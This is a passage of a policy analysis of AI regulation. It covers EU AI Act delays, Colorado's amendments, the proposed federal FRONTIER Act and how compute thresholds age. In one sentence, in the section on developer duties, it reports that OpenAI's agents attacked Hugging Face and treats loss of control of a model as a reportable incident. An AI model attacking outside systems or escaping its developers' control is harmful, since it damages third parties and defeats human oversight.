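
### Objections to the delay

The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, perhaps permanently. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, gives the example of hiring software. A product launched in March 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but may never have to under the new one. The amended law applies the exemption by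 type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product are presumably exempt too.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties. This is plausible, but the incentive already existed under the original dates. A company that launches early also keeps the exemption only if it leaves the system's design largely unchanged, which is a serious constraint in a field where products change every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 in any case.

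Other critics think the EU changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 and have the same reason to ask for more time.

### How these changes compare with a revocation

| Change | Who had to agree | From formal proposal to signature | From signature to the old start date | Result |
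|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | The president | None needed | Duty already applied | Repeal |
| Colorado, August 2025 | Both chambers and the governor | Within one special session | 157 days | Five-month delay |
| Colorado, May 2026 | Both chambers and the governor | 13 days | 47 days | Narrowing and six-month delay |
| EU, July 2026 | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 231 days | 25 days | Delay of 12 to 16 months, some narrowing |

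Legislatures can evidently move fast once they have a deal. SB 26-189 took 13 days, but reaching the deal behind it took two years and two failed attempts. Companies could follow the negotiations but couldn't know how they would end. A careful Colorado employer that began its impact assessments in early 2026 was preparing for a duty that the legislature dropped weeks before the deadline.

Revoking the executive order ended the federal reporting duty entirely, while the Colorado and EU legislatures each kept some of their requirements. A president can revoke an order without the agreement of the people who supported it. In Colorado, however, Rodriguez needed votes from people who wanted a stricter law as well as from those who wanted none, and EU negotiators had to satisfy members who cared about fundamental rights.

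Unlike Biden's order, Colorado's law changed without a change of government, which made the change harder to predict. A president from the other party revoked Biden's order, so companies could at least guess from the polls when it was at risk. In Colorado, the same Democratic governor signed all three laws and the same Democratic senator sponsored them.

### Why a late start date exposes a law

Legislators usually delay a law's start to give companies time to prepare, but the delay also gives opponents time to change the law while it has few defenders. No rejected job applicant in Colorado had yet received an explanation under the AI Act, so none stood to lose that benefit, whereas established federal programmes have beneficiaries who defend them. Supporters also can't point to results from a law that hasn't started, while opponents can cite cost forecasts that no one can check.

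Each legislative session before a law takes effect gives legislators another chance to amend it. If, for illustration, the chance of a change were 30% in each session, the chance of at least one change over three sessions would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Colorado's act went through two regular sessions and a special session before June 2026. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, though it also imposed lighter requirements on fewer companies, some of which supported it.

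Postponing a law also rewards companies that wait to comply. An employer that ignored the 2024 act saved money, and its competitors will have noticed. If enough companies put off preparing, they can truthfully tell legislators that the industry isn't ready. Businesses again asked for more time at Colorado's October 2026 hearing on the new rules, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

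Rules for frontier developers may be less likely to be changed before they apply than Colorado's AI Act and the EU's high-risk duties were. Those two laws cover employers, banks, insurers and software firms of every size, so they had far more opponents than a law aimed at a handful of AI companies would. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, the part of its act closest to the American rules for frontier developers, started on time.

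### Whether delay can mend a law

Supporters of a delay can reply that a law also does little good if it takes effect before anyone can comply with it. Companies would have spent money guessing what the European standards would require, and some would have guessed wrong, with no supervisors yet in place to correct them. A botched start might also have turned more people against the act and led to deeper cuts.

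This is a good defence of what the EU did, since nearly all the high-risk requirements are intact and companies will have to meet them if the new dates hold. It works less well for Colorado. The extra months produced a law that both camps could vote for, but that law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the centre of the 2024 act.

The European dates are still a year or more away. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready, but the old dates were also fixed and were still extended.

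## The FRONTIER Act: a federal statute proposed in 2026

Congress has not enacted a reporting duty for frontier developers. The leading House bill to create one is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill would write into federal law much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. It would also let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing or releasing a dangerous model, a power that Executive Order 14110 did not give anyone.

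### Which companies the bill covers

The definition of a frontier model in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or started to.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
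- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

California counts only revenue, so the two laws would sometimes classify different companies as large. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under California's law. An older firm with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would be large only under California's law.

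### What developers would have to do

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whereas California's law counts it only if someone dies or is injured. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July would probably qualify under the bill.

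Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed it. They would also have to register with the department and, every three months or on another agreed schedule, send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Very large developers would also need an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the department. The annual auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended changes. The bill lists no penalty for failing to carry them out, although the department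 could add requirements through its rules. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As with White House cost-benefit review, the answer depends heavily on the method. The department would set minimum requirements for the assessments, so a new administration could change the results without changing the statute.

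The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to report planned training runs, and it would impose no duties on the owners of large computing clusters. So the government would not regain the advance notice that Biden's order was meant to provide.

### What the text fixes and what it leaves to officials

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write most of the rules. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

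| Provision | Fixed in the text | The department must | The department may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Review it at least every two years | Raise it |
| Revenue and spending tiers | The dollar amounts | Review them at least every two years | Raise them |
| Public frameworks | The duty, its deadline and nine topics | Set minimum requirements within 180 days | Update the requirements |
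| Incident reports | The duty and the 72-hour limit | Set up a reporting channel within 180 days | Ask for more information |
| Annual compliance audit | The duty and the contents of the report | Nothing specific | Ask to see the report |
| Licensed verifiers | The duty, which starts after the first licence | Write licensing rules within 180 days | Order extra assessments |
| Emergency orders | Procedure, time limits and penalties | Lift an order once the danger has passed | Issue an order |

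The duty to publish a framework would be the hardest for officials to drop, because it would apply a year after enactment even if the department wrote no rules. The department would also have less freedom in writing rules than it had with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the bill requires notice and comment and does not exempt the rules from ordinary court review. If a rule were overdue, a person with grounds to sue could ask a judge to order the department to issue it.

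The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it below 10^26. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The power covers only increases, so it is unclear whether a later under secretary could reverse one.

### The emergency power

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there wasn't time. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of that request.

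A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding with its factual basis. Each renewal would require a new finding. A single provisional order followed by one final order could therefore keep a model off the market for 135 days. During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

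The bill would also limit the president. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue if an official tried to use another law. By July the administration had made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models. LawAI, which studies law and AI, sees a serious problem when the government relies on legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this with legislation. The bill would fix only part of the problem, because an agency might escape the limit by giving a different reason, such as the security of its own suppliers.

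Section 8 does not require the secretary to act. The department could receive a verifier's warning, consider it and do nothing, so the section's effect would depend on how willing the officials in charge were to act.

### The June draft and its three-year clause

Obernolte and Trahan first released a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft on June 4. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and also covered AI's effects on the workforce. The draft would have given the government's AI testing centre a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the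 Great American AI Act* (2026), but H.R. 9925 leaves the centre out.

The draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated the use and distribution of AI, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. Congress had already rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

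H.R. 9925 would block less state law than the June draft, but it has no sunset clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this restriction. The bill doesn't define "new", so those states could argue that the restriction doesn't cover obligations they enacted before the federal act. The summary would weigh against that argument, but it wouldn't be part of the law.

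Much state law would remain in force even under the July text. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could presumably continue its suit against OpenAI under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. Whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three areas.

### Whether preemption should expire

An expiry date for the bar on state laws protects the public if Congress writes a weak federal law or fails to update it. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the bar. Companies that wanted a single set of national rules would have had to ask for a renewal, and legislators could have demanded stronger federal duties in return. The expiry clause applied to the bar, so the federal duties would apparently have continued after the bar ended.

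Congress often misses renewal deadlines, as it has with the Defense Production Act. When that act lapses, the government loses a power that no other body takes over. But if preemption lapsed, the states would regain their powers, so an accidental lapse would leave the public with more protection.

State legislators objected that three years was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's frontier bill, at a December debate (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On June 16 he and 202 other state lawmakers asked Congress to remove the bar. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. They warned in their letter that the tech industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according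 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a court read "regulating the development" broadly, a state could lose a law that Congress had not meant to block, and an appeal might take most of the three years.

A temporary bar may also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

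Companies have the opposite worry, since a bar that may end in three years gives them little certainty. A developer that dropped its separate work for California in 2027 might have to restart it in 2030. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the total depends mostly on CCIA's guess about how much state laws slow adoption.

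A sunset clause seems a sensible condition for preemption if the federal duties have no end date. The main uncertainty is whether Congress would let preemption expire once companies had organized around a single national rule.

### The November rewrite

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Trahan has since moved towards his position. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption". The federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the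 end of November.

If the rewrite keeps the 72-hour limit for incident reports, that limit would presumably replace California's usual deadline of 15 days. Other comparisons would be harder. Illinois will require an annual audit from every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, while the July bill reserves its stricter verification for companies with ten times that revenue, measured over three years. Illinois's law covers more companies, but the federal verifier would ask more probing questions. Someone, most likely a judge, would have to decide which law was more protective, and whether to compare them as a whole or clause by clause.

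According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers that use AI systems to build the next models with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement, would have to disclose that work and have it audited.

No committee appears to have voted on H.R. 9925 by early December. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Trahan's version may not be the one that advances. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own framework to her deal with Obernolte.

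People in both parties want a federal law, but they want different ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Fiefia, a Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them.

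Companies are also divided, or at least undecided. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Anthropic supported California's law and OpenAI has called for mandatory federal testing, but neither position shows whether the company would accept federal minimum standards that let states set stricter ones.

### The votes in the next Congress

Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats and Republicans 173, with three seats uncounted. In the Senate, they give Democrats 56 seats and Republicans 44. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, it would need the following Republican votes.

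| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible, given how many Republican state legislators want to keep their own AI laws. Finding 11, a quarter of the party's senators, to override a president from their own party would be much harder. Congress did override Trump's veto in January 2021 to pass the defence act that contains the definition of AI used in H.R. 9925. But that was an annual bill with a large bipartisan majority, and a new AI law would have no such history.

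The bill will probably need Trump's signature, so the rewrite is risky. Floor preemption should please Democrats who disliked the July text, but it gives the White House and the industry much less of what they wanted, since companies would still face every state law stricter than the federal one. Trahan may have to offer a stronger form of preemption, perhaps with a sunset clause, to get the last four votes in the Senate.

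### How the same votes would protect the law

Once the FRONTIER Act became law, repealing it would require clearing the same hurdles. A president could not revoke it alone, as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Forty-one senators could block a repeal bill, so a party with 56 seats, as many as Democrats will have in January, would still be four votes short. If the president supported the act, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain a veto of the repeal.

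This protection is incomplete. A majority of senators could change the Senate's rules to remove the 60-vote requirement. Congress could also put amendments to the act in a spending bill that few members were willing to vote against.

The department's rules would be easier to remove than the FRONTIER Act itself, because Congress could overturn a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act without 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress overturned the licensing rule for verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would still require the department to write one, but the Congressional Review Act would forbid a rule that was substantially the same.

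### How an administration could still weaken it

An unfriendly administration could weaken the act in several ways without repealing it. The simplest is to leave the new office understaffed. The July text gives the office no general funding, and its fees on large developers would cover only the cost of the register. The under secretary would depend on money that Congress approves each year and on a commerce secretary who might not want the office to succeed.

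The verifier duty is especially easy to stall. It starts one year after the department licenses the first verifier able to take on work. The bill requires licensing rules within 180 days but sets no deadline for issuing a licence, so the duty would never begin if the department never issued one. If the president signed the act on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due by August 28 of that year, and large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors by March 1, 2028. The verifier duty would begin under the next president if the department issued its first licence after January 20, 2028.

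The department could also raise the compute threshold so far that no existing model exceeded it. That would take a rulemaking and at least another 180 days, and a court could ask whether the new threshold covered the models that present catastrophic risk. Declining to bring cases would be quicker and safer, since courts rarely review such decisions.

The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue for the federal penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation per day. Enforcement in a state could still change with the governor's party, but no president could stop it everywhere merely by telling federal lawyers to drop their cases. However, a suit by the US attorney general would bar new state suits over the same violations and pause any already under way. If the attorney general pursued that suit slowly or half-heartedly, the states could be held back for years.

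States also have to opt in before they can sue, and the under secretary "may" write the procedures for opting in but doesn't have to. An administration that wanted to keep states from suing could leave those procedures unwritten, and states would then have to persuade a court that they could opt in without them.

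## What it takes to change a compute threshold under each legal form

A rule that is hard to repeal is usually also hard to correct. The compute threshold is the part of AI law most likely to need correcting. Joe Biden's officials chose 10^26 operations in October 2023. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since copied the number, as have the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

### Why a threshold ages

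Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. By a common estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits this figure to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, and calculates that if training a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, matching it would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

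By the same arithmetic, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (10^26 ÷ 3^3) in October 2026, far below the threshold.

The rate is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. After three years, a twofold rate would reduce 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25, while a sixfold rate would reduce it to 4.6 × 10^23.

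Even that range may be too narrow. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then applied the formula C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of its algorithms and k is how much compute alone adds to capability. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share training methods. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because if compute explains less of the progress, better algorithms must explain more.

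Algorithms may not improve at a single rate. Earlier research estimated that they became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the remaining progress they could explain to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The bigger change was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that progress has mostly favoured large training runs.

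If that is right, dividing by three each year overstates how fast small models catch up, and the threshold becomes outdated more slowly than that calculation implies. But Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about large models depend on extrapolation.

Companies have also changed how they train models. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. New post-training methods could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

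Other techniques could let a developer stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model, for example by training a new one on its outputs, can save up to about 90% of the training compute. A developer can also let a finished model use far more compute to answer each question. The thresholds in the order and the state laws don't count that compute.

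### Whether the number should go down or up

Although better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest have probably passed 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 24 models above that number by the end of 2026 and 81 (90% range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

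Both forecasts use a database of notable models, so they probably miss some obscure ones. They also include foreign models that American laws may not apply to. Either way, a threshold meant for a handful of companies could soon cover dozens of models, many of them well behind the best.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives further reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that models just above it pose little risk, or society may get better at defending itself against misuse. Cheaper chips may bring start-ups and universities within the law's reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise Europe's threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26.

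Officials therefore have to decide what the threshold should keep constant. They would divide it by about three each year to keep covering the same level of capability, or multiply it by about five each year to keep covering only models that use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 15 after one year and about 225 after two.

### One change, four legal forms

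Suppose officials want to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations and add a capability test. Developers of models above the new threshold would have to notify the government and test whether each model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Only models that scored above a set level would have to meet the full requirements. Heim and Koessler recommend this kind of two-stage filter.

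Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 is a modest correction. It offsets about 13 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or eight months if it improves sixfold. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 and 77 above 10^25 by the end of 2026, and logarithmic interpolation between those figures gives about 44 above 3 × 10^25. The change would therefore nearly double the number of models that need a first look, but the test would exempt the harmless ones from the full requirements.

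| Legal form | Steps | Realistic time | Who can block it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | New order or a decision by the commerce secretary; agencies write the test | Two to three months | The president's advisers, or a court | The next president, in a day |
| Agency rule | Proposal, comments and final rule | One to three years | White House reviewers, a court, or Congress with the president's signature | A later administration, usually with a new rule |
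| Statute with delegated update power | Agency rule within the limits that Congress set | One to three years | The same, and a court can find that the change exceeds the delegated power | A later administration can change the number; only Congress can repeal the duty |
| Statute with a fixed number | New law | One to two years in a state; uncertain in Congress | Either chamber, or a veto; in the US Senate, usually 41 members | Another law |

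### Under an executive order

A president could make both changes in a new order. Under Biden's order, the commerce secretary could also redefine the reporting conditions without a new order, after consulting four other officials. Neither route requires public comment.

Lowering a compute threshold by executive order might take only a few weeks. Donald Trump signed his revised 2026 order 12 days after withdrawing an earlier version. A capability test would take longer, since someone has to design it and choose the score that counts as dangerous. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to do this for hacking ability.

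Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, so officials could ask for the results of tests a company had already run. It is less clear whether they could make the company run new ones.

A threshold set by executive order may go unchanged even when it is easy to change. The commerce secretary could have replaced the general threshold in Biden's order at any time, but it was still 10^26 operations when Trump revoked the order, 448 days after Biden signed it.

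### Under an agency rule

The Commerce Department has already made a similar change to its export controls on AI chips. Its rule of October 7, 2022 covered chips with a performance score above 4,800. Officials later lowered the threshold to 1,600, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They may have worried that Chinese companies could train large models by buying more of the weaker chips.

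The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that the department published the revision on October 25, 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives its effective date as November 17. Cutting one threshold by two-thirds took 406 days from the original rule, even though export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to take comments before a rule takes effect. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would offset the whole reduction from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 over the same period.

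An ordinary rule can take much longer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed more than three years to put Biden's restored flood standard into effect. The Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose requiring quarterly reports from AI developers, and never finished the rule.

Replacing the measure a threshold uses can be harder than changing the threshold's number. For more than a decade, the government ranked computers for export control by a score called composite theoretical performance. The score was difficult to calculate and ranked newer computers poorly, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The defense and energy departments assessed the government's needs in 2004, and the Commerce Department published the replacement formula in April 2006. Agreeing on a capability test for AI would probably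 be harder, because experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities.

### Under a statute with delegated update power

Congress can put the duty in a statute and let officials change the threshold, as it did for computer exports in 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before sending powerful computers to some countries, and officials had 10 days to object. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1211*, the president can adjust the performance level after consulting several departments. Obama used that power to set a new level and sent Congress a report explaining his reasons, according to his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls*.

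California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027, as Pistillo and Villalobos note. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, but Ansari points out that the AI Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

No American AI statute in force clearly lets an agency change a compute threshold, so the best guide to how long such a change would take is the time an agency needs to amend an ordinary rule. The main advantage of such a statute over an ordinary rule is that officials could change the threshold but could not repeal the duty attached to it.

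A statute's wording determines whether an agency can change the threshold on its own. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it below 10^26, so a lower threshold would still need a vote in Congress. Even a statute that allowed changes in both directions might not let the department add a capability test.

### Under a statute with a fixed number

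When a statute sets a fixed number, legislators have to change it themselves. In California, officials will recommend changes to the definitions from 2027, but the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. If it passed a bill in autumn 2027 on the same timetable as SB 53, the new threshold would take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, matching one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would by then take about 10^24, far below even the new threshold.

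Changing a statute can be faster if everyone already agrees. New York rewrote its frontier law about three months after the governor signed it, because the two sides had settled the changes beforehand. Colorado took two years to replace its AI Act. Legislators could agree to lower the threshold but reject the test, or let companies bargain for weaker duties in return.

The quickest way to change a compute threshold through Congress may be the annual defence bill. One such bill restored Barack Obama's flood margins for military buildings a year after Trump revoked the order that contained them. A separate AI bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and would have to compete with other legislation for time.

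### The argument for waiting

A statute passed early may lock in a poor measure. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave fine-tuning and other post-training out of the compute count, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main training run. The advice was reasonable then, but around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers found better ways to use large amounts of post-training compute. A statute based on that advice would have excluded a stage that was becoming much more important.

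California avoided that mistake by counting post-training compute, but it could not anticipate every change in training methods. Companies now sometimes use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear how much of the first model's compute should count towards the second's. Legislators would have to keep answering questions like this as methods changed.

Supporters of early statutes can reply that a fixed threshold remains somewhat useful. The companies with the largest models will probably stay above 10^26 because they keep building larger ones. The threshold will increasingly miss small, capable models, especially from developers that never train a large one, and it will cover more large models that are no longer particularly dangerous. Despite these drawbacks, the statute would still protect the public more than an order that is no longer in force.

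Early laws also produce information that later laws can use. California will start publishing anonymized incident reports in 2027, which may help legislators choose a threshold. If they wait for a perfect measure before legislating, they will have less evidence to guide that choice.

### The cost of being easy to change

An executive order is easier to correct than a statute, but companies have less reason to invest in complying with it. Suppose, hypothetically, that software for preparing government reports costs $3 million and saves $1 million in staff time each year. Buying it saves money only if the reporting duty lasts more than three years. Biden's reporting duty lasted 448 days. If it had required regular reports throughout that time, a company that bought the software at the start would have lost about $1.8 million.

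Companies don't need every number to stay the same. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations would hardly affect a developer whose models all use more than 10^27. The developer would be affected if the government abolished the reports or demanded a different kind of test every year. Developers with models between the old and new thresholds would need some advance notice, which a transition period could provide without fixing the number for a decade.

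Smaller developers have more reason to object to frequent changes. A company planning a model with 5 × 10^25 operations could find halfway through training that a new threshold requires it to have safety staff and a testing programme. It might make the model slightly smaller or use a technique that saves training compute. Frequent changes could therefore encourage companies to avoid the rule instead of preparing for it.

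### Delegation after Loper Bright

Broad delegation gives a statute some of the speed of an executive order, but it also makes the statute's effect depend more on who holds office. An administration that supports the rules could lower the compute threshold and add a test. The next could make the test easy to pass and raise the threshold so far that the duty, though still in the statute, applies to almost no one.

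A court could also find that the agency had exceeded its authority. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a rule that made herring fishing companies pay for government-required observers on their boats. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but was unclear about who had to pay for them on those boats.

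In *Loper Bright*, the Court acknowledged that Congress can give agencies discretion by statute. It said judges should then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and made a reasoned decision. If a statute let the Commerce Department set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, lowering it to 3 × 10^25 would be fairly safe in court, though the department would still need to explain the choice.

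Switching to a capability test would be legally riskier. If the statute let the department "update the threshold as technology changes", officials could argue that a test is a better kind of threshold, but a company could reply that Congress meant only a number of operations. Judges no longer have to accept the department's reading just because it is reasonable.

The computer export law had a similar ambiguity. Congress wrote composite theoretical performance into the text, but Obama set his threshold using the metric that replaced it. An exporter might have argued that the president could adjust the threshold under the old metric but not switch to a new one. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by naming capability tests and letting the department change both the tests and the passing scores.

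Because judges interpret statutes independently, they can also protect a statute from a hostile administration. If officials claimed that a power to "update" the threshold let them exempt every existing model, a court could reject that reading, but only if someone had grounds to sue. A company released from its duties would have little reason to sue, so someone else would have to bring the challenge.

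### Partial remedies

Scheduled reviews require officials to re-examine an ageing compute threshold, but not to change it. California will review its definitions every year, while the FRONTIER Act would require a review of its compute threshold at least every two years. Heim and Koessler suggested checking at least every couple of months, which would be useful for monitoring but is far too often to pass a new law or rule each time. Officials can also miss a deadline, as the White House budget office did with its first AI memo.

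Congress could discourage inaction by writing an automatic change into the law. For example, the threshold could halve every year unless the department published evidence for a different number. Halving every year matches the slowest rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. But a mistaken formula could bring many harmless models under the law before anyone corrected it.

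A formula could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the workload steady, but a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because a competitor had trained a larger one. The government would also need to know how much compute the largest run had used, which companies often keep secret.

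Congress could set a statutory floor on coverage by letting the department lower the threshold but never raise it above 10^26. It could also let the department add tests to cover smaller models but not to exempt larger ones. The floor would stop a new administration from weakening the law by rulemaking. But by 2030 the law could cover hundreds of models above 10^26, and only Congress could exempt them, even if most turned out to be harmless.

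The FRONTIER Act has the opposite restriction, which gives companies more certainty about the lowest threshold they might face but gives the public less protection as algorithms improve. Setting both an upper and a lower limit would be a compromise, though choosing the limits would mean guessing how fast AI will change.

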